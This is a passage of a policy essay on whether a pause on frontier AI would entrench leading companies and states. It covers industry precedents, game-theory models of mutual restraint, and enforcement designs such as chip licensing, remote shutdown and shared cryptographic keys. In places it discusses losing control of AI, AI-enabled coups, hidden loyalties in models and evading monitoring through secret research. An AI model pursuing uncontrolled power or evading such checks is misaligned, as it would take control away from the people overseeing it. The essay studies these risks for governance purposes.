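Thresholds can also discourage companies from growing. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that an unusually large number stayed just below 50 employees. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for the larger firms. A compute threshold might similarly discourage AI companies from growing, but the comparison is loose because the rewards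 for reaching the frontier are much bigger than those for hiring a fiftieth employee. Few ambitious AI companies would stay small to avoid an audit.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports requiring written safety reports but doubts that they would be hard to game. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it actually uses. A large company can pay people to write both, but a small one that has to choose would probably spend its time on the version the law requires. The rule might therefore burden small companies more than large ones and still give regulators little information.

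### Motive and effect

Much of the dispute is about whether AI companies' stated fears are sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears.

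AI companies' proposals could protect them from competition even if their leaders sincerely care about safety. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in the 1980s that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it was good for business. The laws helped the bootleggers however sincere the Baptists were. At an AI company, one person may have both motives. A self-interested proposal may still be good policy, and critics would have to show that it harms competition more than it helps safety.

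Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want it to weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that was only trying to protect itself would probably ask for a single national rule and immunity for those that comply, so his position counts somewhat in his favour. However, a small company may find it harder than Anthropic to keep up with different rules in many states.

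UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public and most people distrust the industry. But UA.News also reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, so at least part of the lobbying was private. After the leak, one of its chief lobbyists promised to revise the bill, including on whether federal rules should override state laws. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers also have doubts about the antitrust waiver.

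### What happened in other industries

Nobody has frozen frontier AI, so the best evidence on whether rules favour incumbents comes from other industries. None of it involves a general halt to improving a product, and the closest comparisons are rules that treat new firms more harshly than existing ones.

The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, applied to large and small firms alike. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, chiefly Google's and Facebook's, and market concentration rose by 17%. (They measured concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results,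 so a few large shares produce a high number.)

By the end of 2018 the overall increase had faded, though it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. An AI law that required audits might have the same effect, because cautious customers would choose suppliers whose lawyers they trust. The study is less informative about a ban on training, which stops rivals from improving instead of just making them look risky.

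Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied how the same law affected 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The study mostly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 may explain part of the drop. Its findings also apply poorly to frontier developers, who already need billions of dollars to enter the market. They would be more relevant to small companies that build products on other people's models if a law made those companies responsible for testing the models.

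Rules that exempt existing plants are more like a freeze. In the 1970s, US law set stricter pollution limits for new power stations than for old ones. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that this difference made the utilities' equipment about three years older on average, an increase of roughly a quarter. The utilities kept running old plants because replacements would have had to meet the stricter limits. If AI companies may keep selling models they trained before a halt but cannot get approval for new ones, they too will keep running their old models, including those with known safety problems.

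Stephen Ryan studied the American cement industry after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which made new plants more expensive to build. Using a model of how cement companies decide to enter, expand and leave the market, he estimated that the amendments cost between $810 million and $3.2 billion in lost value, mostly because fewer plants entered. Compliance costs alone would suggest that existing companies lost money, but in his model they gained because they faced less competition. This fits Ferguson's worry well. However, cement plants last for decades, while an AI model is out of date within a year or so, so a twelve-month halt would protect incumbents far less unless the approval rules outlasted it.

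New York City capped the number of taxi licences in 1937 and issued hardly any more for almost sixty years. By 2014 a single licence sold for more than $1 million. Competition from Uber and similar companies, which operated under different rules, then brought the price below $200,000 within a few years. The cap enriched licence owners only while it covered everyone who could compete with them. An AI halt might likewise stop protecting the leading companies if the companies behind them improved their models by methods the agreement did not cover, but it would then also fail to keep AI development in check.

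Regulation can also make it easier for later companies to enter a market. Before 1984, the makers of many generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, had to run their own expensive trials to prove that a drug was safe and effective. The Hatch-Waxman Act kept the safety standard but let them rely on the original company's trials if they could show that the copy delivered the same substance to the body at the same rate. Generics accounted for 19% of American prescriptions in 1984, 43% by 1996 and around 90% more recently.

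As drug regulators do with generics, an AI regulator could let a follower train up to the level of a model that has already passed its tests without repeating the whole process. This would work less well than with drugs, because two models with the same scores may not behave alike the way two pills with the same molecule do. The follower's model would still need its own tests for hidden loyalties and other faults, but the follower might avoid the costly work of finding out which dangers to test for.

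The evidence supports the objection where a rule favours what already exists or makes entry more expensive. The broader claim that any safety regulation entrenches incumbents is not supported, because the effect of the data protection law partly faded and the drug law had the opposite effect.

### Who could still enter the market

In the invented example, A, B and C already have models to sell. The definition of "frontier" again determines whether other companies could join them and whether B and C could compete on better terms.

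| Who wants to compete with A | If nobody may beat their own best model | If nobody may beat A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Company B | Sells a model six months behind A's, at a lower price | Matches A's quality from month six |
| Company C | Sells its current model, to about a tenth as many users as A can serve | Improves, but does not reach A's level within the year |
| A newcomer with no model | May not train one, if the rule is read literally | May train one, if it can pay for the compute |
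| A company that builds products on A's model | Has no equal supplier to switch to | Can switch to B from month six |

Negotiators might not notice that a newcomer has no existing model, so any model it built would exceed its limit under a freeze in place. A regulator would presumably have to assign newcomers a starting level, and if that level were low, no newcomer could win customers from A during the halt.

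The newcomer could also enter the market by adapting an open-weight model and selling the result, if someone publishes one and the agreement allows some further training. If B published its model, C and every newcomer would be only six months behind A from that day on. B might do this to push down A's prices, though it would give up its own advantage over C. A ban on new open-weight releases during a halt would close this route and help A considerably.

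B and C can also merge with other companies or sell themselves to A, since the agreement only bans training. If C ran short of money in month nine, A would be an obvious buyer, as Bedoya fears. The purchase would add only about a tenth to A's computing power, but it would remove a company that might have caught up later. A clause barring the leader from buying rivals during the halt would prevent this, though C would still need to find money elsewhere. Without one, antitrust officials would have to decide whether C could have become a serious competitor, at a time when the halt kept C from showing it.

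## Whether a freeze favours the leading states

Some critics say a halt would lock in the advantage that the United States and China have over everyone else. Others say democracies would lose their lead over authoritarian rivals, who could catch up or cheat during the halt. A freeze in place keeps the American lead over China and both countries' lead over the rest, while a common ceiling narrows both leads.

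### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known treaty that treats leaders and followers differently. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested a weapon only in October 1964. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear state, which meant promising never to acquire the weapons and accepting international inspections.

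In return, the non-nuclear states could develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from others, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no date for this and did not stop the five from building more weapons. The Soviet stockpile roughly tripled between 1970 and the mid-1980s. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost the chance to make renewal conditional on disarmament.

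India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. India, which called the treaty discriminatory, held its first test in 1974, seven years after the cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, which gave it much of what the treaty offered countries in return for not having nuclear weapons.

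Many non-nuclear states say that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Yet hardly any have left the older treaty, probably because it also keeps their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

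A freeze in place would resemble this arrangement, since countries whose companies had trained a strong model before the cut-off could keep it. But the nuclear treaty mainly restrained countries without the weapons, whereas a halt to frontier AI would first restrain the two countries closest to the frontier. The leading countries would also earn money from a frozen lead in AI, because other countries would have to rent the best models from them. The 1995 extension is the most worrying part of the precedent for anyone told that a halt will be temporary.

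### One winner or two leaders

Countries such as France, Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates have AI companies, or the money to build them, but no frontier models. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) asks whether such countries can have a say if the US and Chinese governments set the pace of development.

A freeze in place would take away these middle powers' chance to catch up. The UAE-backed institute would stay about six months behind. A common ceiling would let it catch up, but a country with very little compute would still need years to reach it. The export ban in the US data-centre bill would be worse for middle powers than either, since they would have to copy US rules or go without AI chips.

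A freeze would give middle powers some protection against dominance by a single state. A country that relies on American models can now switch to Chinese ones if the price rises or Washington cuts it off, and nobody can take back the open-weight models it has already downloaded. If one state pulled decisively ahead, that country would have no comparable supplier to switch to. I expect most middle powers would prefer two leaders for this reason, as long as the two keep competing for their business.

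Two leading states that police a halt together might stop competing with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1967, but they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because both wanted few countries to have the bomb. The final text included a promise to negotiate on disarmament because non-nuclear states insisted on it. Middle powers would likewise have the most influence over a halt agreement before they signed it.

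Some states that trail in AI would have more influence than non-nuclear states had in 1967. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The Netherlands could therefore ask for an expiry date, or for a vote on raising the ceiling, and expect to be taken seriously. India or Brazil would find this harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, would preserve access to current AI applications. That has some value, but it is less secure than owning a nuclear reactor, because a country that uses a foreign company's model can lose access to it.

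### What democracies might give up

Carlsmith takes seriously the opposite worry, that restraint could help authoritarian states or other rivals, and thinks advocates of AI safety have often been too unwilling to acknowledge it. Democracies might regulate their own companies while authoritarian states leave theirs unregulated. An international halt might give those states time to catch up. The leading state might also have to show its methods to an international body to get approval to resume, and the body's staff could pass them on to a rival.

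Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must keep their lead in AI over the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon make it possible to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. Anthropic sells American models, so a policy of keeping America ahead suits it commercially, but the danger it describes does not depend on its motives.

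Suppose Company B in the invented example is Chinese. A common ceiling would erase the American lead in models within the year. A freeze in place would preserve that lead but make a stolen copy of Company A's model more valuable, because the copy would remain the best in the world instead of going out of date within months. Stealing it would erase the whole lead without a training run that inspectors could detect.

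Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in models matters as much as Anthropic's chief executive thinks. He asks how a marginal advantage in one model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should count for so little. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it does become powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

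His questions weaken the objection most when the lead is a few months and the halt is short. They weaken it less if the halt is long and China ignores it, since China could then gain a large lead. The objection is also much stronger when a country stops alone than when it stops under an agreement that holds.

### Why mutual restraint can hold

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both then race, though both would prefer to stop. Carlsmith gives an example in which this is not so:

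- If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that favours you.
- If your rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of an order that favours the rival.
- If neither rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the order that follows is somewhere between the two.

To see what follows, score extinction as 0 and an order that favours you as 1. Suppose you would find the rival's order half as good, at 0.5, and an order between the two is worth 0.75. If both rush, assume that either is equally likely to finish first, which Carlsmith does not specify. Your expected scores are then:

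| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. If the rival has the same preferences, neither side gains by changing course alone, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Carlsmith adds that a country may cause the race it predicts by announcing that its rival will certainly cheat.

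With these scores, a government does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. If it scores the rival's order lower, at 0.2, it needs to be 84% sure. If the score is below about 0.11, no amount of trust is enough, because a half chance of its own order is worth more than a 90% chance of a compromise. So the governments that most fear each other need the best verification.

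The same arithmetic applies to the objection about lost leads. Suppose the halt lets the rival overtake you, so that the order afterwards is two thirds the rival's and one third yours. You would hold back only if you scored the rival's order above a third. A government that scored it at 0.2 might accept an even-handed halt but would reject this one, however well inspectors could enforce it.

A middle power is not in a position to win the race, so it gives up no chance of winning by halting. In Carlsmith's example, it survives a race at most half the time and a mutual halt 90% of the time. It should therefore prefer the halt unless life under two leading states would be less than about 56% as good as life under one.

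All of this depends on governments believing the risks are this large. If a government thought each was a tenth as large (5%, 6% and 1%), it would hold back only if it scored the rival's order above 0.92, meaning it hardly minded losing. Carlsmith recognises that a state that doubts the danger may race whatever others do, and may not want even a halt that everyone obeys.

### When a halt serves a state's own interest

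In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad losing control of AI would have to look before a state would choose to pause out of self-interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In their model, a leader and a follower each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no such risk. The choice depends on four quantities:

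- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner
- the cost of losing control, *C*, where 1 means that it would be as bad as winning safely would be good
- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, *σ*; the higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

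*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

where *s* is the chance that racing ends safely (0.85) and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, two equal states would both keep to a pause if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if losing control were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these two thresholds, a race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in Carlsmith's example. Lowering *W* to 0.7, or doubling *σ*, reduces the first threshold to about 0.8.

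Pausing is easier for the leading state than for the follower. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both do the same, it will keep to a mutual pause if the cost is at least 0.4. The follower needs a cost of at least 2.8, because it has more to gain by racing while the leader waits. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause even though the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

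The model assumes that pausing leaves the gap as it was, which makes the halt a freeze in place. If it were instead a common ceiling that closed the gap, so that each side had an even chance afterwards, the same formulas would give different answers:

| Kind of halt | Cost at which the leader pauses | Cost at which the follower pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Ceiling that closes the gap | 2.1 | 0.3 |

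This variation is not in the paper, and it assumes that a state which breaks the halt does so at the start. The follower needs persuading under a freeze, and the leader under a ceiling. The ceiling looks slightly easier to agree on here (2.1 against 2.8 for the freeze), but doubling *σ* reverses the order (1.8 for the ceiling against 1.6). These results are not enough to choose between the designs, but they suggest that negotiators should expect each side to favour the design the other finds hardest to accept.

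A threshold of 1.6 or even 2.8 is low if losing control means extinction. But governments act on what they believe, and if they thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. But one of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They also acknowledge that the model treats each state as a single actor, while real governments face elections and may prefer a short-term gain.

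### Secret research

Both calculations depend on knowing whether the rival has stopped. A large data centre is fairly easy to find, because it takes up land and draws a lot of power. Research on better algorithms is harder to detect, because it needs skilled people and some computers for experiments, which could be in a building that is allowed to run existing models. Carlsmith thinks the United States could become confident that China was not building new data centres, and could strike one if necessary. But it could not easily rule out a secret state programme using chips that had escaped monitoring.

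He compares this to the ban on biological weapons. The 1972 convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, went on to run a huge secret programme at many sites. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

A secret AI programme with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably need more than two years to catch up, so it threatens a twelve-month halt much less than a ten-year one. But B is only six months behind A and doesn't need to train anything in secret, because the agreement lets both work on better methods all year.

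Even if two governments sincerely wanted to stop, each might continue this research because it expected the other to. Carlsmith worries that this hidden race would limit how long any halt could last and make the parties more likely to abandon it early. He still guesses that, for at least a few years, a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident that nobody was building potentially world-ending AI.

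Hiding such research is probably easier in a country without a free press or legal protection for whistleblowers, so the worry that democracies would lose out is strongest here. But democracies have also kept large secrets, including the project that built the first atomic bomb.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not negotiated a halt. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024, both governments said that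 people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* reports that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate.

In an interview published as The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, proposes a negotiated "freeze-in-place". Washington and Beijing would order their companies to stop training, developing and deploying their most advanced models. Technical experts from around the world would then look for ways to prevent terrorists and hostile states from misusing AI, and to prevent people from losing control of it. The freeze would last until they succeeded, and competition would then resume with the safeguards built in.

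Rice argues that nobody would get ahead or fall behind during the freeze. This should appeal to Americans who fear losing their lead, but it is a poor offer to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Such a threat might work, but it could also confirm the suspicion that Sullivan describes.

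Amodei wants coordination with China on AI safety but also wants to prevent it from catching up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). He repeated in his November essay that the United States should keep its export controls in place while it talks to China. A policy adviser objects in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China is unlikely to negotiate with someone who calls it a "grave danger".

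In September, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Kumari). The Chinese replies were also hostile, at least in public. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026). The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the slowdown proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

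But that same week Beijing's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that this reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. If so, China's leaders may fear losing control of AI more than the foreign ministry admits, and in both models that fear makes restraint worthwhile. Rice similarly argues that a government that depends on control has little interest in AI that nobody controls. Top Trump administration officials, meanwhile, doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

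When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements, which refer to exchanging views on "risks and benefits" but not to the pace of development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged both sides to begin discussing the pace of development.

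On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

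Neither leader offered to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, though VOA reports that it allows some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence.

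## Who enforces a halt and who decides when it ends

If Washington and Beijing agreed to a halt, somebody would have to inspect the data centres, punish cheating and decide when training could start again. Opponents object that this would give the enforcers the kind of concentrated power a halt is meant to prevent. An authority that can shut down any large data centre can use that power against its enemies, and an official who decides which company may train a stronger model can ask for something in return.

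### Saying stop without owning any AI

The objection is weakest inside a single country, because a regulator can stop a technology without owning any of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software. The agency had no planes of its own to sell while Boeing's best-selling aircraft was grounded.

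Carlsmith thinks AI regulation within a country could work the same way. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would give the regulator a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the step is acceptably safe. Officials with no stake in the race would review it confidentially, and the companies would go on competing. He worries little about a government's power to stop or allow AI development within its own country, since governments already use this kind of power on other new technologies.

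In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how domestic regulation could grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government before large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator would not need to be large, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

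The comparison with aviation is weaker in one respect, because governments also want what AI companies make. A president who controls the regulator might want a company's strongest model for the police or the army. He could tell the company that approval will come sooner if it removes its limits on how the security services may use its models. A court could overturn an unlawful refusal, but a company that got its approval would have no reason to sue.

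A halt could do more damage if the government exempted itself. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a halt had the same exemption, A, B and C would have to stop while the army's laboratory continued, perhaps with researchers it had hired from them. The government would then be the only frontier developer left, and it would also control the armed forces.

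When a halt ends can also depend on appointments. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause would end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Presidents nominate a department's senior officials and the Senate confirms them, so either could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, unable to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. A president who wanted to end the pause sooner could instead appoint allies and have them issue weak rules.

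### Why rival states have no neutral referee

Rival states have to decide together when to end a halt to frontier AI, because the halt fails as soon as one leading state resumes. Countries could decide separately when to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, because a plane that flies in America does little harm in China. Europe's regulator cleared it in January 2021, after American regulators had, while Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

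An international body could decide for the states, but Carlsmith worries that its staff would pass the leading state's methods to a rival. If both sides also suspected each other of running secret programmes, every approval would speed up the other side's programme and shorten the time a halt could last.

Governments have reason to suspect international inspectors. In January 1999, American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspection mission in Iraq as cover for spying on the Iraqi government.

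Most of the ways around this problem would concentrate power further. The rivals could share all their methods, perhaps in a single joint project, but the leader would lose its lead and the world would have one frontier developer. One state or coalition could impose the rules without consulting its rivals, but it would need overwhelming military strength, and it might want stronger AI than it allowed anyone else. The rivals could avoid sharing secrets by halting with no procedure for resuming, but they would then have no agreed way to end the halt. Carlsmith hopes that AI might help assess a model without revealing its secrets, though rival governments would first have to trust the AI.

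### Four designs for enforcement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a draft treaty under which the two main rivals, the United States and China, would check each other rather than rely on a neutral referee. The two countries would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system from day to day. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

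Nobody could carry out a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would see the training data but might learn hardly any secret methods, because developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The problem Carlsmith describes would return when the halt ended, since developers would then want to use methods not on the list.

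Under this draft, either of the two governments can stop the other from abusing the system, but nobody can stop them if they abuse it together. A laboratory in France or India that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from Washington and Beijing. Its government could join the council's discussions only by invitation, unless the two founders admitted it as a member. The coalition would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions against violators and could go on to disrupt their projects by other means. Unauthorised development that broke the limits would automatically count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could use even a minor breach as an excuse to attack a rival's data centre.

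Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, would build more of the enforcement into the chips. Chips could be designed not to exceed a set amount of computation, or to stop working without a valid licence, and large clusters could be shut down remotely. Sellers would verify their customers' identities, and a global registry would track the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, which employers withhold before workers can spend it and auditors check afterwards. Regulators would still fine violators and seize illicit chips, but the controls would often prevent forbidden runs from starting.

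A remote shutdown is much less violent than bombing a data centre, but it also needs fewer people. Officers can refuse an order to bomb, while a shutdown might need only one official with the right password. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise worry about AI-enabled coups because a leader would no longer need other people's cooperation. Anyone who wanted to misuse this "pause button" would try to control whoever issues the licences.

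Several states could share control of the chips instead. Belfield describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. In the version Finke mentions, signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them can halt the others' development by withholding its key. No state has to trust a referee or threaten an attack, and anyone who wanted to resume training alone would need every key.

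The weakness of shared keys is that a state whose signature everyone needs can blackmail the others, for example by demanding trade concessions. Suppose each key holder independently has a 10% chance of refusing, for good reasons or bad. If all must sign, training resumes 81% of the time with two holders but only 35% with ten. If any seven of ten signatures were enough, it would resume almost 99% of the time, but then seven allies could ignore the other three. Finke assumes that the signatories would be the NATO countries and China. NATO has 32 members, so China would hardly accept anything less than a veto.

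Belfield's keys control only the start of a new frontier training run. If they controlled whole data centres, a state could also switch off the AI that a rival's hospitals and banks use every day.

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a US-led partnership of allied governments and AI companies. It would gradually move frontier training into one project rather than stop it. Chipmakers would sell the newest chips to this project first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. Private developers could still train smaller models and build on the project's models, but they could not stay at the frontier on their own. Belfield concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He replies that rising costs already limit frontier training to a few giant companies, and that an allied project would be harder to misuse than a purely national one because the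 partners would want a say and could leave.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and the allies only to be informed or consulted. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An ally that left the AI project in protest might fare no better.

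| Design | Who inspects | Who can punish | Who approves resumption | Whom someone seeking power would have to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | The regulator and outside auditors | The regulator and the courts | The regulator | The regulator, or the president above it |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | American and Chinese inspectors | Member states | The United States and China together | One of the two governments to block, both to act |
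| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Auditors of chip sales and use | Regulators, and whoever can shut down chips | Whoever issues chip licences | The licence issuer |
| Shared keys | Each key holder before it signs | Any key holder | All key holders | One holder to block, all to resume |
| Allied project (Belfield) | American agencies, with some access for allies | Governments that can withhold chips | The US government, for each new run | The US government |

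### How much surveillance a halt needs

Each design depends on detecting cheating, and governments can use the same tools against their opponents. Monitoring chips is the milder kind of surveillance. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run cannot answer in time, so the auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

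Monitoring research is more intrusive because it means monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A government that keeps a list of its leading AI researchers and may question them can also intimidate the people most likely to expose its misuse of AI. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is doing secret research would be "extremely scary in itself".

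Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because better methods make small computers more dangerous. They would require monitoring for any cluster of more than sixteen H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if methods become three times as efficient every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could do after two and a half years what sixteen did at the start. After five years, one of today's most powerful gaming graphics cards would have enough raw speed to do the same.

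Without limits on research, inspectors would therefore have to check ever smaller machines, eventually including those in people's homes. This would matter little in a twelve-month halt, because the threshold would have to fall only from sixteen chips to about five. In a ten-year halt, governments would have to monitor either scientists or almost everyone.

### Who benefits if nobody agrees

Every halt needs a rule for what happens if the parties cannot agree on how to end it. Under the draft treaty, the council changes the limits only by consensus, so either the United States or China can keep them in place. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap on training compute. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end, so a government that wanted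 to resume would only have to wait for it to expire.

Earlier agreements offer little guidance on when a halt should end. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most have rules for states that want to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events", and decided for itself which events qualified. Finke would include a similar clause in a halt agreement, with four months' notice, in case a state outside the agreement starts to catch up.

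He also examines conditions that could trigger an increase in the cap, and the parties could abuse or dispute each of them:

- A fixed date is easy to verify. But developers who expect the halt to end can prepare to restart, and everyone with a stake knows exactly when to lobby.
- A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough. Governments might disagree with it about how to weigh unemployment against extinction, and they would be reluctant to give it the final word.
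- The absence of serious AI incidents seems objective, but somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.
- The creation of a shared global project could also end the halt. A state whose participation was essential could then prolong the halt by staying out, and the project might become more powerful than any single signatory.

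Scher and colleagues' possible conditions for ending a halt include a globally monitored project and years of successful research on keeping AI under human control. Belfield considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable. If he is right, a halt that could end only through such a project might never end.

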